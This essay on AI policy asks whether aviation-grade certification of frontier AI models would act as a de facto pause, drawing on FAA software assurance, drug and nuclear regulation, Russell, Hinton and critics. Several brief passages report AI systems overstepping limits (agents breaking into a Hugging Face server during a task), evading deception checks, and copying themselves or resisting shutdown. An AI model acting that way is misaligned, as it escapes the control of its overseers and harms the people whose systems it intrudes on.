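# Would Aviation-Grade Safety Certification Amount to a Pause on Frontier AI?

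## What aviation-grade assurance demands and what a de facto pause would be

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models, use them in-house and sell access to them. No US federal law requires them to get approval first. By contrast, an airliner may not carry the public until a regulator has approved its design, a process called type certification. The maker must supply evidence of safety gathered throughout development.

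Some people want frontier models to face an approval gate like aviation's, a legal rule that nobody may train, use or release a model until an authority or authorised assessor accepts it. Critics reply that this would amount to a de facto pause, meaning a halt or severe slowdown caused by a requirement that does not itself order one. Whether they are right depends partly on what aviation regulators require and partly on what counts as a pause.

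### One function, from hazard to certificate

In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers connect the pilot's stick to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. One job of those computers is to move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down.

Engineers start with a hazard assessment, in which they list the ways this function could go wrong and work out how each would affect the aircraft and the people in it. The elevator might respond sluggishly, stop responding, or move fully down with no command from the pilot. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, calls each of these a "failure condition" and grades it by its effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for makers of large aircraft, describes one accepted way to do the assessment. A condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually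 with the loss of the aircraft, as an elevator moving fully down on its own would. A sluggish elevator might be only "major" if it gave the crew much more work but left them in control.

The grade then sets both how rare the condition must be and how rigorously the developer must build any software that could cause it. The probabilities below are from the FAA, and the counts of software objectives are from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.

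| Severity of the failure condition | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Usual software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 1 in 1 billion, or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | about 1 in 10 million, or less | B | 69 |
| Major | about 1 in 100,000, or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | about 1 in 1,000, or less (no calculation needed) | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | 0 |

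The FAA tells designers to show both that a catastrophic condition is unlikely and that the aircraft would survive the failure of any single part, however reliable. So the elevator gets several computers, separate wiring and more than one hydraulic supply, and engineers calculate the chance that enough of these fail on the same flight to disable it.

Spare computers do little against a mistake in the program, though, because if they all run the same code, they all make the same mistake at once. Testing is not enough either, because with complex functions nobody can list every state the system might enter, or the list is too long to test. For these cases the FAA accepts "development assurance", planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

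For software, the usual route is the DO-178C standard. The FAA says it contains objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. The objectives depend on the software's level, which the developer does not choose. Engineers determine the level under ARP4754, a separate guideline for whole aircraft systems, according to Ansys, another software vendor. An error in the elevator program could cause a catastrophic condition, so the program would ordinarily be Level A.

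The evidence begins with requirements, such as how fast the elevator may move at a given airspeed. Developers break each one down until a programmer can write code from it. They also keep records that let anyone trace a requirement to its code and tests, or a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. If code has no matching requirement, somebody has to resolve the discrepancy. Reviewers check the requirements, design and code, and for many Level A objectives the reviewer must be someone other than the author. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

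That last measure is structural coverage, and it gets stricter with the level. Suppose the program passes a command to the elevator only if the stick signal is valid and at least one of two sensors agrees with it. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations. Under the levels that Hardware AI Review sets out, Level C tests must run every statement, which one test could do here. At Level B, the tests must make the decision come out both ways, which takes two. At Level A, engineers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes four. A real flight-control program contains thousands of these decisions.

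All of this feeds into type certification, in which the manufacturer and the regulator agree which rules apply, add special conditions for features the rules did not foresee, and settle how the manufacturer will show compliance with each. The manufacturer then carries out the analyses, ground tests and flight tests, and regulators or their delegates check the results. For software, the FAA (2013) told applicants to submit their development records to its certification office. The agency decided how involved to be, but the applicant had to do the work whether or not the agency reviewed it. The manufacturer therefore bears the burden of proof, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the aircraft does not enter service.

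At the end, the regulator issues a type certificate for the aircraft design, with no separate certificate for the elevator program. If the manufacturer later changes the program, it must at least check how the change affects the original safety assessment, and a big enough change requires a new compliance plan. Having to reassess after changes would matter a good deal for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, warns that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

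### What the one-in-a-billion figure covers

People who call for aviation-grade AI often have the top row of the table in mind. The figure in that row applies to each catastrophic failure condition of an aircraft's systems. It is neither a limit on crashes of the whole aircraft nor a measured failure rate for software.

Its origin makes this clearer. As the FAA recounts, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They wanted the new aircraft to do better than that tenth, so the limit for all systems together became one in 10 million. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

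10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition.

The figure of 100 conditions was assumed for convenience. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. Over that time, one condition exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.09 times, and 100 such conditions would be expected to occur nine times in total. The FAA does not treat these probabilities as accident-rate goals, and it does not accept a calculated one in a billion if experience shows that the condition can happen.

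Nobody could confirm the 10⁻⁹ figure by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. For hardware, engineers calculate it by combining the measured failure rates of parts that fail independently. Software has no comparable rate, because it does not wear out and an error in it is present in every copy from the first day. This makes the common practice of printing 10⁻⁹ next to "Level A", which Rapita Systems follows, easy to misread. The severity of a failure determines both the figure and the level, and meeting one is not evidence of meeting the other.

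Some proposals for AI would go further than aviation does. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that an authority set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. A statistical tool would then sample a neural network's behaviour and compute an upper bound on its failure rate. The paper presents this as aviation's approach applied to AI. Like aviation, the proposal sets an acceptable failure probability in advance, but it applies that probability to the software itself, which DO-178C never does.

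Levy and Perl also report that no commercial crash on record traces to a failure in software certified under the standard. The claim depends on a narrow sense of "failure". In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a flight-control program repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor. The program did what its requirements specified, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem faster than they did. DO-178C evidence protects well against code that departs from its requirements but only weakly against requirements that are wrong. Nobody yet knows how to write the requirements for a general-purpose model.

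### Nuclear plants and drugs

Nuclear licensing covers a specific plant, site and operator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can certify a reactor design separately from any site, which resembles type certification, but the owner still needs a licence that depends on earthquake and flood risks at the site, emergency plans and the operator's competence. A company must also have a permit or licence before it builds the reactor, whereas an aircraft maker may build prototypes and fly them with test crews before it has a type certificate.

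Drug regulators rely much more on outcomes. A company needs clearance to begin trials in people, then runs successively larger ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug for a stated use if its benefits outweigh its risks. The company need not explain fully how the drug works, and the agency may knowingly accept serious side effects. This approach might suit AI models, whose developers cannot fully explain how they work either. But trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a given injury, the trial can rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is far above one in a billion, and regulators depend on reports after approval to find rarer harms.

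### When a requirement becomes a pause

One meaning of "de facto pause" is that no model can pass, because no amount of money can yet produce the required evidence. Every model covered by the rule then waits until researchers invent new methods or the regulator asks for less. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels that illustrate this, though they were not meant to. These levels grade how far outsiders can trust an audit, whereas aviation's levels grade how much harm an error could do. They judge the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a law that demanded the top level today would stop frontier development until that level became feasible.

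The effect would be different if models could pass certification but only at great expense. The richest developers might pay while smaller ones dropped out, or all developers might certify fewer models and make each a bigger advance. Frontier development would stop only if certification cost more than even the leading developers could earn from a model, so the more likely result is fewer companies at the frontier.

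The remaining possibility is that passing certification takes too long, which can only be judged against the current pace of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group, combines dozens of benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scoring 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scoring 150. According to Epoch AI's 2026 figures, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated the pace at about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterward, so the two estimates of the current pace are similar.

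The top-scoring model also changes often. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023. By Epoch AI's count, 17 models led after it through June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none for longer than 98 days. This count somewhat overstates the turnover, because any higher score makes a model the new leader, even when the gap is within the margin of error. Still, at the median pace, about seven new models would take the lead during a one-year review.

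Even so, a year's delay need not reduce the rate of progress. Suppose the rule covers only public release, so developers can build the next model while the regulator examines the last. The public sees nothing new for a year. After that, models arrive as often as before, each a year late, and the best public score again climbs by 14 points a year. Progress does slow if developers must wait for each model to finish its twelve-month review before starting the next. If a new generation takes six months to build and adds 7 points, each 7-point gain then takes eighteen months, which cuts the rate by two-thirds, to under 5 points a year.

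Which case applies depends largely on what the rule restricts. If it restricts only release, a developer can still use its best model internally, including to build the next one. Some evidence suggests that this help is valuable. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. That is one project, and AI may not explain the whole rise.

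A gate on internal deployment would take that help away, but it would also cover dangers that a release rule misses. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm without being part of a product that outsiders use. A gate on training would be the most restrictive, since the model would not exist until someone approved it. An assessor cannot test an untrained model, so the decision would have to rest on the developer's plans, its security and forecasts of what the model will be able to do. This is closer to permission to build a reactor than to anything in type certification.

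## The view that a slowdown would be welcome

Some supporters of an approval gate accept that it might halt frontier AI and do not count this against it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, made this case to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He argued in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that the makers of aircraft, reactors and medicines must show that a product meets set safety criteria before they sell it, and that AI developers should have to do the same. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote.

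### Russell's tolerable-risk argument

A government first decides how much risk of each kind of harm people should have to live with. The limit gets stricter as the harm gets worse, much as the FAA's does for failure conditions. The developer then has to show that its system stays within the limit. If the evidence is missing or inconclusive, the regulator withholds approval, even if nobody has proved the system dangerous. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes Russell in February 2026 still asking governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

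Russell gave the Senate no numerical limits, but he offered some in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He reasoned that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

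Russell relies on developers' own estimates of the actual risk. Whitworth lists 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk of xAI and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. None of these estimates specifies a time period, so they are hard to compare with an annual limit. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, however, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%.

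Suppose the figure is exactly 10% and the risk is the same every year. Then the annual risk r satisfies (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9, which makes r about 1.05%, or one in 95. That is about a million times Russell's looser limit and ten million times his stricter one. Russell's own multiples are smaller and would follow from a 10% risk spread over a century. The last row of the table is for a sceptic who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller than that.

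| Assumed risk of extinction | Average risk per year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over 10 years | 1 in 95 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10% over 100 years | 1 in 950 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1% over 100 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Russell's limits for extinction are only 10 to 100 times stricter than his limit for a meltdown, which is lenient given how much worse extinction would be. The looser one, a one in 100 million chance per year, amounts to 82 expected deaths a year with 8.2 billion people alive. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, his limit for meltdowns would allow 0.001 expected deaths a year from each reactor. Holding extinction to the same number would require an annual limit of about one in eight trillion.

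### How much depends on the estimates

The estimates are weak evidence. In *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, Wood (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said the risk is significant but experts are guessing at the odds. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* reports that Hinton's own figure is 10–20%, which he has acknowledged is a personal estimate without detailed statistical analysis behind it. The estimates also don't always refer to the same event. Financial Express gives Hinton's figure as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, whereas CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* gives it as the chance that AI eventually takes control. Amodei's 25% was for catastrophic harm, which need not mean extinction.

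Still, even a lower estimate of the risk leaves developers over Russell's limit. The sceptic's estimate in the table, one in 1,000 over a century, is 1,000 times the looser limit. That limit allows a risk of about one in a million over the whole century, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about systems nobody has built yet. Critics take this as a sign that the standard is impossible to meet.

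The limit itself is easier to dispute. Russell's nuclear figure varies between accounts. He gave Whitworth one in ten million, but Koch uses one in a million in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for existing reactors is much looser than either, at one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If extinction had to be ten times rarer than that, the limit would be one in 100,000 a year. Hubinger's 10% over a decade would exceed it about a thousandfold, but the sceptic's figure would just pass, so whether development could go ahead would depend on which estimate was used.

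Russell can also make the argument without endorsing any estimate, because he wants developers to bear the burden of proof. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), he complains that companies admit to risks as high as one in three and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers". If developers must show that the risk is low, a guess is not enough, whether it is 10% or 0.001%.

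The estimates still matter only as a reason to require certification for AI at all. Nobody asks makers of household appliances to prove that their products won't cause human extinction, but when the head of an AI company puts the chance of catastrophe at one in four, that seems like a good reason to ask for proof. Someone who thinks human extinction from AI is pure speculation will reject the argument at this step, before the arithmetic matters.

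Some evidence suggests that companies could not currently show compliance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade them. Cumming, writing for the institute, says that in December 2025 none of the eight companies assessed had a robust strategy for controlling smarter-than-human systems. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that existential safety was again the weakest category in the institute's next assessment. As Axios points out, the panel includes Russell and others who already share his concerns, so the grades are not independent support for his view.

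### Why the developer should carry the burden

The moral case rests mostly on consent. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), Russell says that governments that leave AI companies alone are letting them "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He told Whitworth that building AI more powerful than people would be like putting the whole world on a plane that never lands. Airline passengers can decline to board, but people could not opt out of the risk from such AI. The developer chose to take that risk and profits if it succeeds. It also knows the system best, so it is best placed to produce evidence that the system is safe.

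The usual alternative is to let companies release products and then make them pay for any harm. An analyst interviewed in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* would have AI companies buy insurance, so that insurers would judge how safe each model is. This could work for fraud or a faulty medical answer, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

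Russell also thinks many developers would privately welcome a rule that bound them all. According to Bove, Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but that investors would remove any who did so alone. One of these executives, whom Russell has not named, told him that only a government could stop the race and that no government would act before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. This account is second-hand, and what an executive says in private may differ from what the company's lobbyists tell legislators. If it is true, a halt imposed on every company would solve a problem the companies cannot solve themselves.

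### Hinton's drug-approval proposal

In October 2026 Hinton proposed that AI companies should have to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Entrepreneur reports that he told the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that drug approval takes "about $1 billion worth of work", and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". The idea had come up at a closed-door briefing with US senators, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026).

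In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, Hinton says he wants companies to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model "does more good than harm". Russell caps the risk regardless of the benefits, whereas Hinton weighs the two, so a very useful model could pass Hinton's test with a risk that would fail Russell's. Hinton's test also covers only release, not training or internal use. He cites thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as proof that releasing first and suing later is the wrong order.

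It is unclear whether Hinton wants a slowdown. Huxiu reports him saying that AI will not and should not stop, because it is already too valuable in science, medicine and education. Yet Tom's Guide quotes him calling it "foolish to keep developing these things" until people understand how to live with them. The most likely way to reconcile these statements is that he wants today's kind of AI to continue under supervision and anything much smarter than people to wait. He also signed a 2025 call for a ban, which fits that reading.

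### A ban with conditions

That call is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

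Russell signed the statement too, but he denies that it is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In his comment for Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he describes it as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) calls it a ban, which seems more accurate. Development would be prohibited from the first day, and evidence of safety alone would not lift the prohibition. Unlike an aircraft maker that has proved its design safe, developers would still need public support, even if every scientist thought their system safe.

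In another respect, the Statement is milder than a gate on all frontier models, because it restricts only superintelligent systems. But it is hard to tell in advance which training run would produce one. Russell conceded to the Senate that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would catch only the systems posing an existential risk, or how to identify their precursors. In the meantime, he proposed minimum rules for every system on the market, including bans on copying itself, breaking into other computers and giving guidance on biological weapons. He made clear that a system could obey them all and still be dangerous. Even so, the rules would prohibit conduct that has already been reported. Financial Express describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into a server at Hugging Face, another AI company, while carrying out an assigned task.

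Supporters of a halt also disagree about whether it should end. Russell believes safe superintelligence is possible by "a long, narrow, difficult technology path" that the industry is not following. He told Whitworth he hoped that, if the AI investment bubble burst, a "decade of respite" would give researchers time to change course. According to Russell, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), see no way to make superintelligence safe. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think-tank, argues for prohibition on the grounds that such systems could copy themselves and resist being shut down. A standard that no system ever met would give these authors what they want, but for Russell it would mean that the research had failed.

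### What a halt would cost

Russell's limit takes no account of what people would lose by waiting, and by his own figures they would lose a great deal. He told the Senate that general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which he valued at about $14 quadrillion today. Better healthcare and faster science would come on top. If a halt delayed all of this by one year, then at a 5% discount rate it would cost

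14 × (1 − 1/1.05) ≈ 0.67 quadrillion dollars,

which is several times the world's annual output.

Extinction would destroy the whole $14 quadrillion and kill 8.2 billion people. At $10 million a life, roughly what US agencies use, the deaths add $82 quadrillion, for a total loss of $96 quadrillion. A year's delay costs $0.67 quadrillion, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.67/96, or about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk really is 10%, a year of good safety research might lower it by that much. But once the risk had fallen below 0.7%, no further delay would be worth its cost, and Russell's looser limit allows only about 0.0001% over a century. This rough calculation therefore supports a substantial pause, but not one that lasts until developers meet his standard. Counting future generations would make the loss from extinction much larger and justify a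 longer pause.

The Statement's supporters reply that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. Hardin quotes several who want AI tools built for specific problems in health, energy and education. This is a good defence of the Statement, but a weaker one of aviation-grade certification for every frontier model, which would also hold back the general-purpose models that many scientists and doctors now use as tools.

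Russell also replies that nobody has the right to gamble with people's lives without asking them, however large the prize. The institute's poll suggests that many Americans share this view, since 64% said that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The poll came from the group running the campaign, so it deserves some caution. But delay also imposes risks without consent, because patients may die waiting for a treatment that AI would have found.

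A permanent halt would also cost much more than a temporary one. On the same figures, giving up general-purpose AI for good would cost the full $14 quadrillion, which is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is above 14/96, or about 15%. Pichai's estimate is below that and Amodei's is above it, although Amodei's covers more than extinction. The case for a permanent ban therefore depends far more on the disputed estimates than the case for a temporary one does.

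## The view that certification would be a ban under another name

Russell would accept a halt if developers could not prove their models safe. Many critics think that developers obviously can't, and that demanding such proof therefore amounts to asking for a ban. People were already arguing about this in April 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) objected to letting companies release a model as long as outside testers find nothing wrong with it. Akash wanted companies to supply evidence that their models were safe, and a government or government-approved body to review it.

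### Ban or paperwork

One commenter answered, "If you think that AI development should be banned, you should say that." Akash asked what the proposal had to do with a ban, since requiring developers to show "beyond-a-reasonable-doubt" that their models are safe seemed quite different from banning development.

The commenter argued that no model would pass if officials enforced the rule literally, because nobody knows how to prove a model safe. An easier standard could let models pass, but what it required developers to show might have little to do with safety. The comments under *Reframing the burden of proof* include two examples. A developer might have to submit a six-thousand-page "proof" to a government bureau, which only companies with compliance departments could manage, or prove something narrow, such as that its model will never output a racial slur.

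Akash's own example of sufficient evidence seems to support the first half of the dilemma. *Reframing the burden of proof* gives the example of understanding fully, or nearly fully, how a model makes its decisions. No developer understands a frontier model that well today, so no frontier model could be released under this criterion. Akash admitted that researchers had no "concrete answers" yet about what evidence would be enough, and wanted to err on the side of caution until companies could produce it.

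Another commenter preferred the term "burden of evidence" and expected that, in practice, a company would report spending a certain amount on red teaming (paying people to attack the model) and finding no problems. Models could pass that test, but it would prove much less. The discussion also quotes Evan Hubinger's warning that checking a model for deception might be harder than training it not to deceive, because a capable model may try to evade the check. If regulators treated a behavioural test as the definition of safety, developers would have little reason to do the harder work.

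Aviation certification, however, avoids this dilemma. The FAA requires only adequate confidence, and its paperwork is useful because engineers learned over decades, partly from crashes, which evidence indicates that an aircraft is safe. Whether an AI rule would become a ban, empty paperwork or something better therefore depends on whether anyone has comparable knowledge about AI.

### Can regulators write the standard?

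Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that the US regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Third parties would test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model whose risks were unacceptable. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also thinks that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the most important dangers. But he thinks regulators can make a start now because the dangers have since become clear.

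Officials can know that a danger exists without knowing how much evidence of safety to ask for. Dean Ball, a former White House staff member who was about to join OpenAI, made this argument in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Earlier that June, after officials learned of a way around some of the safeguards on Fable, a new Anthropic model, the administration used export controls to bar everyone except US persons from using it. Anthropic could not check its users' status, so it withdrew the model worldwide. Ball complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. He predicted that officials would answer "no" to every request for a general release until they had a standard.

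In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) explains the episode with a parable about a country with no drug regulator. A company there releases a cancer drug that could save millions of people. A handful of patients end up in hospital, and the government, which has never had to weigh a drug's side effects against its benefits, bans the drug indefinitely.

Ball's prediction was too strong, since Fable returned within weeks with tighter safeguards. Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that even then, nobody knew what had made the restricted models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Londoño, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, dislikes formal licensing but thinks this improvised version may be worse. If Congress set up the regime, officials would at least have to publish their reasons and hear appeals. The Fable episode is therefore good evidence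 against requiring approval before setting a standard for it, but much weaker evidence against certification under published rules.

The critics doubt that good rules would follow soon, partly because few officials have worked on frontier AI. Ball writes that senior officials fired a new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, within days of hiring him, although he had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. The government could hire private assessors, but they would also need to know what to look for.

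Ball also thinks people can learn what a good standard looks like only by using models in the real world. If so, requiring certification before release would block the experience regulators need to write the standard. This argument is persuasive for safeguards against misuse, because millions of users will try things no tester thought of. But AI developers can gain some of that experience by releasing a model to a small group first, much as aircraft makers fly prototypes. Nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone, so for that risk, the one that worries Russell most, experience can't replace evidence gathered beforehand.

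Without a standard, officials have to use their own judgement, and critics expect them to use it politically. Castro (2026) argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all commercial use of the company's frontier models. He also compares models to publications, which the US government generally cannot require anyone to submit for approval. On this view, an approval requirement could act as a ban on whichever company was out of favour, even while its competitors' models were approved.

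### Who could afford to comply

Other critics expect certification to shut out small companies but not large ones. Howard (2023) warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing would concentrate power. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that audits are fixed costs, which a large company can absorb easily and a startup cannot. If certifying a model cost $50 million, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 1% of it, while a company with $100 million would spend half. The article argues for legal liability for harm instead, because liability grows with what a product does. It also quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, who suspects that Amodei's calls for outside oversight are a "bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to bring the regulator under the industry's control.

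As a historical example, Townhall says the Civil Aeronautics Board did not approve a single new trunk carrier, or major airline, in 40 years. But the board controlled routes and fares, while the FAA handled safety. After Congress deregulated routes and fares in 1978, many new airlines started up even though their aircraft still needed the FAA's approval. The lesson seems to be that regulators should not decide whether a market needs another competitor, which has little bearing on safety certification.

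Legislators can also exempt smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require only the largest developers to hire licensed assessors for continuing checks. It would cover companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A $50 million assessment would cost such a company less than 1% of a year's revenue.

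However, an exemption doesn't help if there are too few assessors. Amuse on X, a political commentator's newsletter, imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. It argues that the shortage "does the work a ban would have done". If three AI assessors each spent nine months on one model at a time, they could finish four models a year. If the roughly seven models that take the lead on Epoch AI's index each year all needed approval, the backlog would grow by about three models a year, and each developer would wait longer than the one before. Aviation-style certification of each model could create this queue. The FRONTIER Act would not, because its assessors would review a company's safety practices and would not have to approve each model.

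The complaint that certification would favor large companies is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that it would be a ban. If no model could pass, Anthropic and OpenAI could not release new models either, and Ball notes that developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release. If those two companies could pass and startups could not, the rule would hurt competition, but frontier AI would continue. A critic can hold both views only by arguing that large companies would profit from a freeze, for instance by continuing to sell their existing models.

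### What drug approval cost patients

Newspapers can name the victims of a dangerous product that a regulator approved, but the people who would have benefited from a useful product it delayed usually never find out. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought this made aviation a misleading model for AI. Too much caution in aviation mostly costs money, so the public rarely complains, whereas too much caution at the FDA can lead to patients' deaths. The participant expected AI regulators to face the FDA's problem.

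The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure these hidden losses in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Before 1962, an American company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it if the agency did not object in time. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required evidence that the drug worked, and kept it off the market until the FDA explicitly approved it, even if the agency simply failed to act.

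Peltzman used figures from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the drug market. He then used that relationship to estimate how many would have appeared from 1963 to 1970 without the new law. He predicted about 41 a year, but the actual average was about 16, or 61% fewer.

Peltzman concluded from sales records and expert ratings that the law had done little to reduce the share of new drugs that were ineffective, which suggests that the missing drugs were not just useless ones. He reasoned that sales of a useless drug should fall as doctors learn that it doesn't work. He put the overall harm to patients at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs.

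Later work suggests that he attributed too much of the decline in new drugs to the law. The decline had begun before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were less strict. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug, which is a large effect but only part of the decline.

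Peltzman's use of sales to judge whether drugs worked is also doubtful, because doctors can prescribe a useless drug for years. The FDA reviewed drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Delay also sometimes protected patients from harm. British doctors prescribed practolol, a heart drug that the FDA never approved, until the mid-1970s, when its maker withdrew the tablets because they had damaged patients' eyes and abdominal linings.

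Even by Peltzman's figures, drug approval severely slowed the introduction of new drugs but did not ban them, since companies still introduced 16 a year. They could do so because companies knew how to run clinical trials and the FDA knew how to evaluate the results. AI developers have no equivalent method for showing that a model is safe, so the drug record may understate how much certification would hold back AI. Critics often cite nuclear power as a closer parallel, although how far regulation caused its high costs is disputed.

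Amodei himself thinks drug approval is too slow. He writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory system, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work. He wants faster approval for drugs discovered with AI's help, but argues for stricter rules on AI itself because its dangers are new and could emerge very quickly. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why an AI regulator would avoid the excessive caution he sees at the FDA. Castro expects an AI regulator to be slow, noting that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, and adds that foreign developers would keep releasing models in the meantime.

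### Calling a ban a ban

The LessWrong commenter was also objecting that certification is less candid than a ban. Legislators who propose a ban have to say what it covers, how long it lasts and why the benefits are worth giving up. These questions are hard to answer. Lorica, for example, asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would apply to a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. Voting for certification lets legislators avoid such questions, because they can say they favour safety and leave a regulator to refuse every application.

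The charge of disguising a ban does not apply to Russell, because he openly accepts a halt. It better fits someone who presents certification as routine while privately expecting every model to fail.

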